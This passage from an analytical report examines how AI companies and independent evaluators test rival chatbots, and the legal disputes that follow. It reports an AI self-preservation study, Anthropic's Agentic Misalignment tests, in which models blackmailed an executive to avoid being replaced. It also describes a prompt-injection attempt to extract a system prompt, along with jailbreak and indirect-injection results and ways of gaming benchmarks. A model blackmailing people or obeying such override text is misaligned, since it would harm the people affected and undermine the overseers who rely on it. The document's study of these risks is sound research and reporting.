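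Accounts conflict about what became of the talks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes them as ongoing in late September. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". This is weak evidence, because Ehsan writes for an investment site and was relaying a podcast. It does fit The Information's headline, which puts the near-agreement in the past. No report of a signed deal seems to have appeared since.

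Ehsan suggests two reasons why lawyers might object. The first is that a tester learns where its rival's model breaks. This matters less under the reported terms, which covered only models that any customer can buy, although relaxed filters would reveal more. The second is legal liability, an argument he takes from Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it of a danger, the warning becomes evidence that the company knew about the danger. The 2025 reports already contained such warnings about models on sale, and both companies had agreed to publish them. A binding contract with regular rounds of testing would produce many more.

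The companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum about attempts to copy their models, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that this work had been going on for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). Such work need not include testing each other's models.

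The developers have turned to outside specialists for testing by agreement. In November 2026 OpenAI announced contracts with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than Anthropic saw in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that an evaluator's staff might carry secrets to a competitor, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and the measures under discussion included a ban on working at two laboratories at once. Companies that fear this are unlikely to give a competitor's own employees the same access.

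## False accounts in court and in accusations of copying

None of the companies whose chatbots Meta tested appears to have sued over it. The closest court cases are in medical AI, where OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025, accusing them of gaining access to its chatbot dishonestly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 false accounts, but that much larger dispute seems never to have reached court.

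### The borrowed doctor's number

OpenEvidence's chatbot answers medical questions from published research. Members of the public may ask it two questions a week. Health professionals who register get unlimited free use of a more powerful model. To register, they enter their National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number issued by a US government agency.

On 26 February 2025 OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Montreal company with a similar product. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accuses Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, of registering with the number of a real practitioner in Florida and then trying to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape how the chatbot replies. According to the complaint, he used prompt injection, which means slipping a command to the model into an ordinary-looking message.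 One message asked about the side effects of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, then told the chatbot to ignore that question and provide its system prompt. The complaint says he also typed "Haha pwned!!", gamers' slang for crushing an opponent, in the same series of messages.

OpenEvidence did not object to benchmarking, which it called "widely accepted" and compared to a soda maker buying a competitor's bottle and tasting it. It argued that prompt injection was more like sneaking onto the competitor's premises, or posing as a trusted colleague, to get the recipe. By that analogy, the Cannes contractors were doing something closer to tasting, because they recorded replies that any user could get. But they also posed as someone else, which a soda maker does not need to do to buy a bottle.

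Pathway answered much as Meta would a year later. In Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), its lawyers wrote that companies in the field "often create accounts to benchmark the competition". They said that Mullie was a licensed doctor in Canada, where doctors have no such number, and that he had used his own name and email address. They said the whole affair was one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. They also accused OpenEvidence of the same conduct, saying that its technical lead for engineering, who is not a doctor, had opened a Pathway account as a credentialed physician.

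OpenEvidence says the number belonged to a real person, while Pathway says only that it was inaccurate. Both were writing to win a lawsuit, and the case ended before either account was tested at trial.

OpenEvidence filed two more suits in June 2025, against Doximity, a networking platform for clinicians, and Veracity Health. Doximity bought Pathway, and in October OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway because it could press the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It kept the right to refile the suit. Within days, OpenEvidence also settled with Veracity Health, which it had accused of breaking its terms of service to get information from the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

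The Doximity case lasted longest. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenEvidence accused Doximity executives of impersonating physicians over several months. *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, a comparison of the cases by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says OpenEvidence also accused them of asking the chatbot outright for its "secret code". Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* records that Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the suit as an attempt to stifle fair competition. Doximity also brought its own claims for false advertising and defamation. OpenEvidence replied that its statements were true, were opinion or came from other people.

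*Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle everything. Five days later, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that they had settled. They had been fighting over discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Those documents might have shown what Doximity's executives wanted and what they did with the replies.

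### Anthropic's 24,000 accounts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In its post of 23 February 2026, it alleged that three Chinese developers had used Claude anyway, through resellers that ran networks of false accounts, and had exchanged more than 16 million messages with it to train their own models.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the developer |
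|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers against set criteria, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, checked against its public product plans |

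The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller opened another.

The accusation is more convincing for some developers than for others. It is hard to think of a benchmark that would need MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic was still watching when MiniMax released the model it had been training. DeepSeek's figure is much smaller, a little over three times the size of one Cannes round, so Anthropic's case there depends more on content, such as requests that Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Such reasoning is useful for training, but a researcher who studies reasoning might want it too. Anthropic published one prompt, which it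 described as an approximation of those it had seen, and no logs that outsiders could examine.

None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted that DeepSeek had also said nothing about similar claims that OpenAI sent to a US House committee earlier that month. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI alleged that Chinese companies had used third-party routers, which pass requests along and hide their origin.

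The replies came from the Chinese government, after Washington took up the accusation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing took protecting intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reported. On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). These general denials do not establish what any of the companies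 did with Claude's answers.

Anthropic's later figures are far larger. EconoTimes reports that in September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI. In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, while its filters blocked fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. All these figures are Anthropic's own measurements of traffic that only it can see.

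Anthropic also has interests beyond protecting Claude. In the same post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. Computer Weekly points out that many people also accuse the American developers of training on other people's data without permission. Those accusations make the developers less sympathetic, but they do less to weaken the evidence.

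### What the terms of service forbid

Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the developers of violating corporate law, but Anthropic's post cites no statute. In most of these disputes, the argument starts with the contract. The Next Web summarises the terms of the three companies that Meta tested, and The Decoder reported the relevant rule in Anthropic's terms.

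| Company | What its terms forbid | Bearing on Cannes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety testing it did not ask for, attempts to bypass safeguards, use of replies to build competing models | The ban on uninvited safety testing fits closely; the ban on competing models depends on how Meta used the replies |
| Google | Efforts to get around its safety filters | Fits prompts meant to trick Gemini, less clearly plain questions |
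| Character.AI | Harmful, exploitative and illegal content | Might cover sexual prompts from accounts registered to minors |
| Anthropic | Use of its models to develop competing products | Meta is not known to have tested Claude in this project |

In The Next Web's summary, only OpenAI's terms mention testing. Google's rule depends on what each prompt tried to do, which may be why Google could not say whether Meta's contractors had broken it. Character.AI's rule covers content, so a tester could ask many questions about homework without breaking it.

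The summary mentions no rule on false birth dates, but OpenEvidence's terms include rules against false details. Users agree to give "only accurate and current information" and not to "impersonate or misrepresent your affiliation with another person or entity". A contractor who poses as a 13-year-old and conceals that she works for Meta would break both rules. The terms also forbid attempts to circumvent any protective technological measure, and OpenEvidence argued that prompt injection was such an attempt.

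### Breach of contract

OpenEvidence sued Pathway in Massachusetts, where a company claiming breach of contract must show that the two sides had an agreement, that the other side broke it, and that the breach caused harm. Pathway denied that there was an agreement or any harm. It argued that terms do not bind website visitors who never click to accept them. But Mullie had registered an account, and OpenEvidence said he expressly accepted the terms when he did so. The Cannes contractors also registered accounts, so they would have difficulty using the same defence.

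Contractors accepted the terms for Cannes under invented names, and a target company would have to connect them with Meta. An earlier American case suggests that it could. LinkedIn litigated for years against hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 a federal judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had created false identities on the site.

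Harm would be harder to prove. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI paid for the computing behind tens of thousands of replies, a small sum for companies of their size. Google has said that Gemini responded properly to the prompts it saw. To claim more, the companies would need evidence that Meta used the replies to improve a competing product. Anthropic could argue that it lost more, because it says its answers were used to develop rival models.

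### Unauthorised access after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. It applies to anyone who obtains information by entering a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. A violation can be a crime as well as grounds for a lawsuit, which is one reason courts read the Act narrowly.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper reason did not change that. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written rule can lower the gate or only a technical barrier can.

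The facts of *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided a year earlier, were closer to those of Cannes. Academic researchers planned to give job websites false information, which the sites' terms forbade, to find out whether the sites discriminated by race and sex. In its *Memorandum Opinion*, a federal court in Washington concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. This is one trial court's view, and it does not stop a website from suing for breach of contract.

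Under the gate test, Meta is in a better position than Pathway. The Cannes contractors used a false birth date to get a teenager's account, which normally has more restrictions than an adult's, while Mullie's false number removed a limit of two questions a week. Pathway argued that he could have sent the same messages without an account, since the website was open to everyone. But under that limit, the eight messages that OpenEvidence quotes would have taken a month. The developers that Anthropic accused would have the most trouble, because Anthropic had closed Claude to China and banned accounts that resellers then replaced.

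Pathway also relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a federal appeals court said that breaking a website's terms "without more" does not violate the Act. But the court held Power Ventures liable for continuing after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. OpenEvidence sent Pathway such a letter on 19 December 2024 and alleges that Pathway tried to get in again afterwards. Meta did not face this risk because the companies it tested did not know about the testing and so could not tell it to stop. If Meta resumed Cannes after a company had told it to stop, its legal position would be worse.

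A private lawsuit under the Act also requires a loss. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway replied, citing *Van Buren*, that the Act concerns technological harm such as corrupted files. A company that never notices a secret test spends nothing investigating or blocking it, so undetected tests are harder to sue over.

Since May 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy protects people who look for a flaw in order to test or correct it, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of service or its users safer. It also says that some breaches of terms of service, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring and rental sites, do not justify charges by themselves. Meta could argue that making its own chatbot safer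 for teenagers qualifies, but it would need evidence that it did so. It also kept its findings from the three companies best placed to fix any flaws in their own chatbots. The policy binds only prosecutors, so competitors can still sue testers.

### Trade secrets and digital locks

OpenEvidence's leading claim was that Pathway had taken a trade secret. Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A competitor breaks the law if it acquires the secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. Reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works, is allowed.

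Using false credentials is a kind of misrepresentation, but Pathway argued that it had acquired nothing and that the statute does not cover a failed attempt. It also complained that OpenEvidence had never described the contents of the system prompt, even to the court in private, and noted that Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) wrote that it is uncertain whether a chatbot's instructions are still secret if the chatbot will give them to anyone who asks in the right way. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) found that lawyers and law professors considered the trade secret claim the most interesting in the suit.

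On the known facts, trade secret law hardly applies to Cannes. The contractors lied about their ages, but a chatbot's reply to a worried teenager is not a secret, since any teenager who asks can read it. Bulk collection might be different. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that copying millions of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could get a single quote for free. A company that accuses another of distillation might use that reasoning, but the argument would be weak for a round of 45,000 prompts spread over three chatbots.

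OpenEvidence also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Pathway replied that signing in through an ordinary account does not break a lock. It cited a 2024 decision in which the US Copyright Office had refused to exempt AI research from the ban. The Office's reasoning favours testers. It found that the ban "does not inhibit the research described by proponents" where researchers use adversarial prompting, so they needed no exemption for it. If courts take the same view, the Cannes contractors broke no lock by typing questions into a chat window. The Office's finding gives no protection against a breach-of-contract claim.

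### Why the tester's records decide the matter

Most of these rules, including OpenAI's ban on competing models and the Justice Department's policy, depend on what the tester wanted or what it did with the answers. So does any large claim for damages. The target company's logs don't establish the tester's purpose or how it used the answers.

Several of the signs Anthropic relied on would also fit an honest evaluation. DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and Anthropic used a Claude model as a grader when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but a team that benchmarks rivals would want to test the new model just as quickly. Payment details and request data can identify the company behind an account, but they are weaker evidence of the account's purpose, which is what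 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about in August 2025.

OpenEvidence had the same problem with Pathway. In a December 2024 letter, it asked what Pathway had obtained and how Pathway had used it. Pathway declined to say and offered only a "voluntary pause". OpenEvidence therefore sued, quoting eight messages as evidence of what Mullie had tried to do. It alleged that Pathway had used its secrets, but only "on information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for things they suspect but cannot yet prove. Pathway then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that those allegations were speculation. A target company needs the tester's documents to make its case, but may need a good case before a court will order the tester to produce them.

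The useful documents for Cannes would be Meta's instructions to Covalen, the guide for scoring replies and the list of people who received the spreadsheets. Documents written before the first prompt would be stronger evidence than an explanation written after WIRED called. Logs of who opened those spreadsheets, and of any copies made for the teams that train Meta's models, would test its denial about training better than anything on OpenAI's servers.

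## Evaluators who test without permission and publish the results

Meta's only account of what it did with its rivals' answers is a one-sentence denial. Other testers have examined companies' models without asking and published what they found, so the companies could fix the faults or dispute the method. These testers include a campaign group, a benchmarking firm, a US government office, a rival developer and a security start-up. They differed in what they hid, and several had a stake in the results.

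### Three more invented teenagers

The test most like Cannes became public on 6 August 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, had opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one with mental health problems, one with an eating disorder and one interested in drugs and alcohol. According to CCDH's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers recorded their screens during conversations of up to two hours, guided by 20 prompts written in advance. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by claiming that it was for a presentation or a friend.

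The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. Its report, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), describes a chatbot that usually warned the user against risky behaviour and then gave detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The chatbot also wrote a suicide letter to a child's parents on request.

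The researchers then repeated their questions on a larger scale. They collected 1,200 responses to three lists of 20 prompts, which works out at 20 answers per prompt. Repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. CCDH classed 638 responses, or 53 per cent, as harmful. Education Week (2025) reports that 47 per cent of those, about 300, led to a follow-up message that encouraged more harmful behaviour.

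The 1,200 responses appear to have come through OpenAI's API rather than the teenagers' accounts. If so, the 53 per cent measures how the model answers dangerous questions in general, and only the recorded conversations show how ChatGPT treats a user registered as 13. The test used only three personas, but its long conversations tested something that the single prewritten messages of Cannes probably missed.

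CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that the chatbot had "practically no guardrails". The evidence doesn't support that, since CCDH counted 562 of the 1,200 responses as not harmful and the Associated Press found that warnings were typical. CCDH is a campaign group that benefits from alarming results, and it decided for itself which answers were harmful. But it published its method and showed the conversations to a news agency, so readers did not have to rely on Ahmed's description.

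OpenAI replied at once, saying on 5 August that it was still working on how ChatGPT identifies and handles sensitive situations, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. The answer was vague, but OpenAI at least knew what CCDH had found. It learned about Meta's prompts on the same subjects only ten months later, when a reporter called.

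CCDH tested OpenAI's models again after publishing. *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published in October 2025, reported that the newer GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53 per cent of 120 prompts, against 43 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and that the test came before recent improvements. The first objection is fair, and OpenAI could make it only because CCDH had explained how it accessed the model.

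CCDH probably broke the same contract as Meta, since OpenAI had not asked for CCDH's tests either. OpenAI does not appear to have taken legal action over either project.

### Artificial Analysis tells the laboratories to expect secret accounts

Artificial Analysis compares AI models and publishes rankings. Its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith described its "mystery shopper policy" on the Latent Space podcast episode *Artificial Analysis* (2026). The company registers accounts that don't use its own web domain and runs its intelligence and speed tests through them, so that the developer can't identify the customer. It tells every laboratory it works with that it does this.

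The policy exists because developers sometimes let Artificial Analysis test a model through a private endpoint, a network address set up for one customer. Hill-Smith said it was "totally possible" that the model behind a private endpoint differs from the one the developer serves to the public. The secret accounts let Artificial Analysis run the same tests on the public service and compare the results.

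To make that comparison, it has to separate a real difference from chance. Hill-Smith said the company repeats its tests until the 95 per cent confidence interval for its combined score, the Intelligence Index, is about one point either way. If the errors in two such scores are independent, the difference between them has a margin of error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. A one-point gap between a model's scores on the private and public endpoints would therefore give no cause for suspicion, but a five-point gap would need an explanation.

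Hill-Smith said no laboratory had ever objected, because each wants to believe that its competitors can't manipulate the rankings either. The policy shows how notice of the programme works in practice. The laboratories have also more or less consented, which none of the Cannes companies had done. Their reason for accepting the policy depends on Artificial Analysis treating them all alike, and a laboratory might feel differently about a rival's secret accounts.

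The company also makes money from the industry it ranks. It says nobody pays to appear on the public rankings, but it sells subscriptions to large businesses and private benchmarking to AI companies. A secret account protects the results against special treatment by the developer but not against pressure from a paying customer, which is a matter for the independence rules for evaluators.

Secret accounts also do not stop developers from optimizing their models for well-known benchmarks. Hill-Smith called this optimization the biggest problem in benchmarking. Laboratories know which abilities the benchmarks measure, and they can improve those abilities without making the model much better at anything else. He gave the example of competition mathematics, where models have become exceptional although the skill carries over only partly to work such as programming.

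### Models that anyone can download

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did not need dummy accounts to test models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so CAISI could run the models on its own machines. DeepSeek had in effect given permission for others to test its models without telling it.

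CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI later published an evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

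The government that published these comparisons also wanted American AI to win. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the DeepSeek results, he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The method may also have favoured the American models a little, because a downloaded model lacks any filters that its owner's API adds. Filters alone probably don't explain a gap between 94 and 8 per cent. DeepSeek's weights are public, so the company or anyone else can repeat the tests.

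### Anthropic's published scores for its competitors

Anthropic has tested competitors' models outside its exchange with OpenAI, apparently without asking their owners first. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in the kind of fictional scenario Anthropic also used in the exchange, where a model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80 per cent. Like the blackmail results from the exchange, these are evidence only that such behaviour can occur.

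Anthropic's published results are some evidence that it does not choose tests to flatter Claude. Claude tied for the worst score on blackmail. In a November 2025 test of political even-handedness, Anthropic sent models pairs of requests that took opposite sides of a contested issue and checked whether both got equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. A Claude model did the main grading, which could have favoured Claude, although Anthropic also tried other graders.

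Anthropic released the materials for both tests, so a competitor that disliked its score could rerun the questions with a different grader. Meta could also have released the Cannes prompts, if necessary after it had finished using them. Anthropic published rankings in which competitors came out ahead, which weakens the argument that a developer must hide its comparisons to protect its commercial position.

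### Gray Swan and its partners

The security company Gray Swan keeps the most extensive public record of this kind. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contained 78 reports on individual models and 17 benchmarks. They cover flattery of users, reward hacking (cheating to get a good score without doing the task), and safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run them on new releases and publish the results, but keep the questions private so that they do not end up in training data. Gray Swan does not state on the tracker's main page whether developers get any warning.

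Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming competitions in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. In the round of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Nvidia's Nemotron also did worst on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article, gives the probability of compromise across 15 attacks as 94.3 per cent for Nemotron and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If that means the chance that at least one of the 15 succeeds, and each attack works independently with the same probability p, then the chance is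 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, which makes p about 17 per cent for Nemotron and under 0.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Nemotron would still be far weaker, but most single attacks on it would fail.

Nvidia is also Gray Swan's partner. UA.News reports that the two companies have developed 12 new safety tests together. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. Nvidia's poor results suggest that Gray Swan does not favour its partner.

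A partnership can influence a benchmark in ways that the scores don't show, though. A developer that helps write a test may know the questions, or at least the kind of weakness being tested, and could prepare its models accordingly. Gray Swan keeps its questions from everyone else for that reason. The partner can also influence which risks get tested.

Other companies besides Nvidia are involved on both sides. A change log on the tracker, dated 2 December 2026, mentions a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, which ranks models from Meta's competitors, but gives no details of Meta's contribution. Gray Swan offered a prize pool for red teamers jointly with leading AI laboratories, according to a press release of 20 October in its *Latest News*. The tracker's change log also lists results for Nemotron together with Cygnet, Gray Swan's line of protective products, so Gray Swan appears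 to sell a remedy for a weakness that it measures.

Artificial Analysis has a connection with Nvidia too. Nvidia and Microsoft wrote a classification of AI risks that is now part of the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a ranking of models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Nvidia's models compete with those in the ranking, and the list of risks determines what the ranking measures. A shared classification is still a reasonable way to make tests comparable, and there is no sign that it has distorted the results.

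Neither Gray Swan nor Artificial Analysis is fully independent of the industry, but readers can take these connections into account because the companies announced them. A rival that tested in secret and published nothing would be even harder to judge.

### How a warning can spoil a test

Testers who hide their accounts assume that a developer would behave differently if it recognised them, and Bucknall and colleagues warned that it might. The best evidence that a company will take advantage of recognising its testers comes from the car industry, and two episodes in 2025 involved Meta's AI models.

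Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software used information including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, a car on rollers follows a standard pattern of speeds while its steering wheel stays still. When the software detected that pattern, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The regulators had not given Volkswagen the date of any particular test, but the software could detect one because the procedure was predictable.

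Meta used a more open method with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place in this ranking. An "experimental" variant tuned for conversation had earned that place, not the model that people could download. Meta mentioned the difference in its announcement, but not prominently. The downloadable model later ranked around thirty-second. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was customised, and they changed their rules.

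Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let developers enter unreleased models privately, see the scores and choose which model to release. The researchers asked the Arena's anonymous models who had made them and, from the replies, counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out. A model can be wrong about its own maker, so the count is not exact.

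Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true strength plus random error from a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of 10 equal variants will on average score about 1.5σ above its true strength, and the highest of 27 about 2σ. If σ is 10 points, a developer with 27 variants would gain about 20 points from luck alone. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to show that such errors occur, and the copies got different scores.

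The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulation was flawed. They argued that variants differ in quality, so a developer that tries several and releases the best one has found a better model. They also said that any developer could enter private variants and that they had announced the policy in 2024. Both sides are partly right, because a winning score usually reflects both real quality and luck, and new votes on the released model would gradually remove the luck. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which sells models that compete with Meta's.

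Volkswagen's software recognised a test and changed the car's behaviour, whereas Meta did not have to recognise anything because it chose which model to submit. The Llama 4 case shows that an AI developer may give a known evaluator a different model from the one it gives the public, which is the risk that Artificial Analysis's secret accounts address. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer spotting an evaluator's ordinary accounts and switching models, but it would be technically possible. Anthropic says it traced reseller accounts to particular researchers from request data, and a developer could use the same kind of data to route an evaluator's questions to a more careful model.

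All of this evidence concerns what a developer knows before or during a test. Disclosure afterwards can affect only the next round. A company that reads the published prompts might fix its model's responses to those and little else. To avoid this, Gray Swan publishes scores but keeps the questions private. CCDH published its results in August 2025 and still found many harmful answers in October.

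Publishing also helped to expose Volkswagen. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment and published emissions far above the laboratory figures for two of them. The report did not name the models, but regulators followed it up. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. The regulators kept testing and refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015, about 16 months after the report, the company admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests.

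## What AI laws require of testers and of the companies that hire them

Regulators could act against Volkswagen because they already had the power to refuse approval for its next models. AI laws passed since 2024 mostly govern what a developer does with its own model. None of the laws, codes and agreements below would clearly have required Meta to tell OpenAI, Google or Character.AI about Cannes. A few let an authority question Meta, which might have revealed the tests. If Meta had used the results to claim that its chatbot was safer than a rival's, advertising law would have required it to have evidence for the claim.

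Most of these rules are also newer than Cannes. When the largest known round ended in August 2025, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had just taken effect, and no American state had a law in force for the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. California's first such law was in force by 21 April 2026, the last date Cannes is known to have been active. The other state laws take effect between 2027 and 2029.

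### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

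Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

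These duties apply only to models that the provider itself supplies. When Meta's contractors tested ChatGPT, OpenAI had the duty to evaluate the model behind it. Article 55 does not forbid other companies from testing that model or require them to report what they find.

Harm to teenagers might count as a systemic risk, because the Act's definition includes foreseeable large-scale harm to public health or fundamental rights, which is much wider than the American definitions discussed below. But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and this harm may not be, since even a fairly weak chatbot can give a child a starvation diet. If Meta did treat this harm as a systemic risk of its own model, and measured that model against its rivals' replies, the Cannes results would probably belong in its technical documentation, which must describe evaluation methods and results.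 Meta would have to show that documentation to the AI Office on request, but not to its rivals.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a provider complies with the Act. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The request must concern the provider's own compliance, so the Commission could not use Article 91 just to find out how Meta studies its competitors. But it could ask how Meta reached a conclusion about the safety of its own model, and a full answer might have to mention Cannes.

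If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the provider's model through an API or with access to the source code. The Commission can appoint experts to do this. They must have the right technical expertise, work objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The independence requirement would stop a Meta employee from evaluating an OpenAI model for the Commission. The powers in Articles 91 and 92 have applied only since 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them during the period when Cannes is known to have been running.

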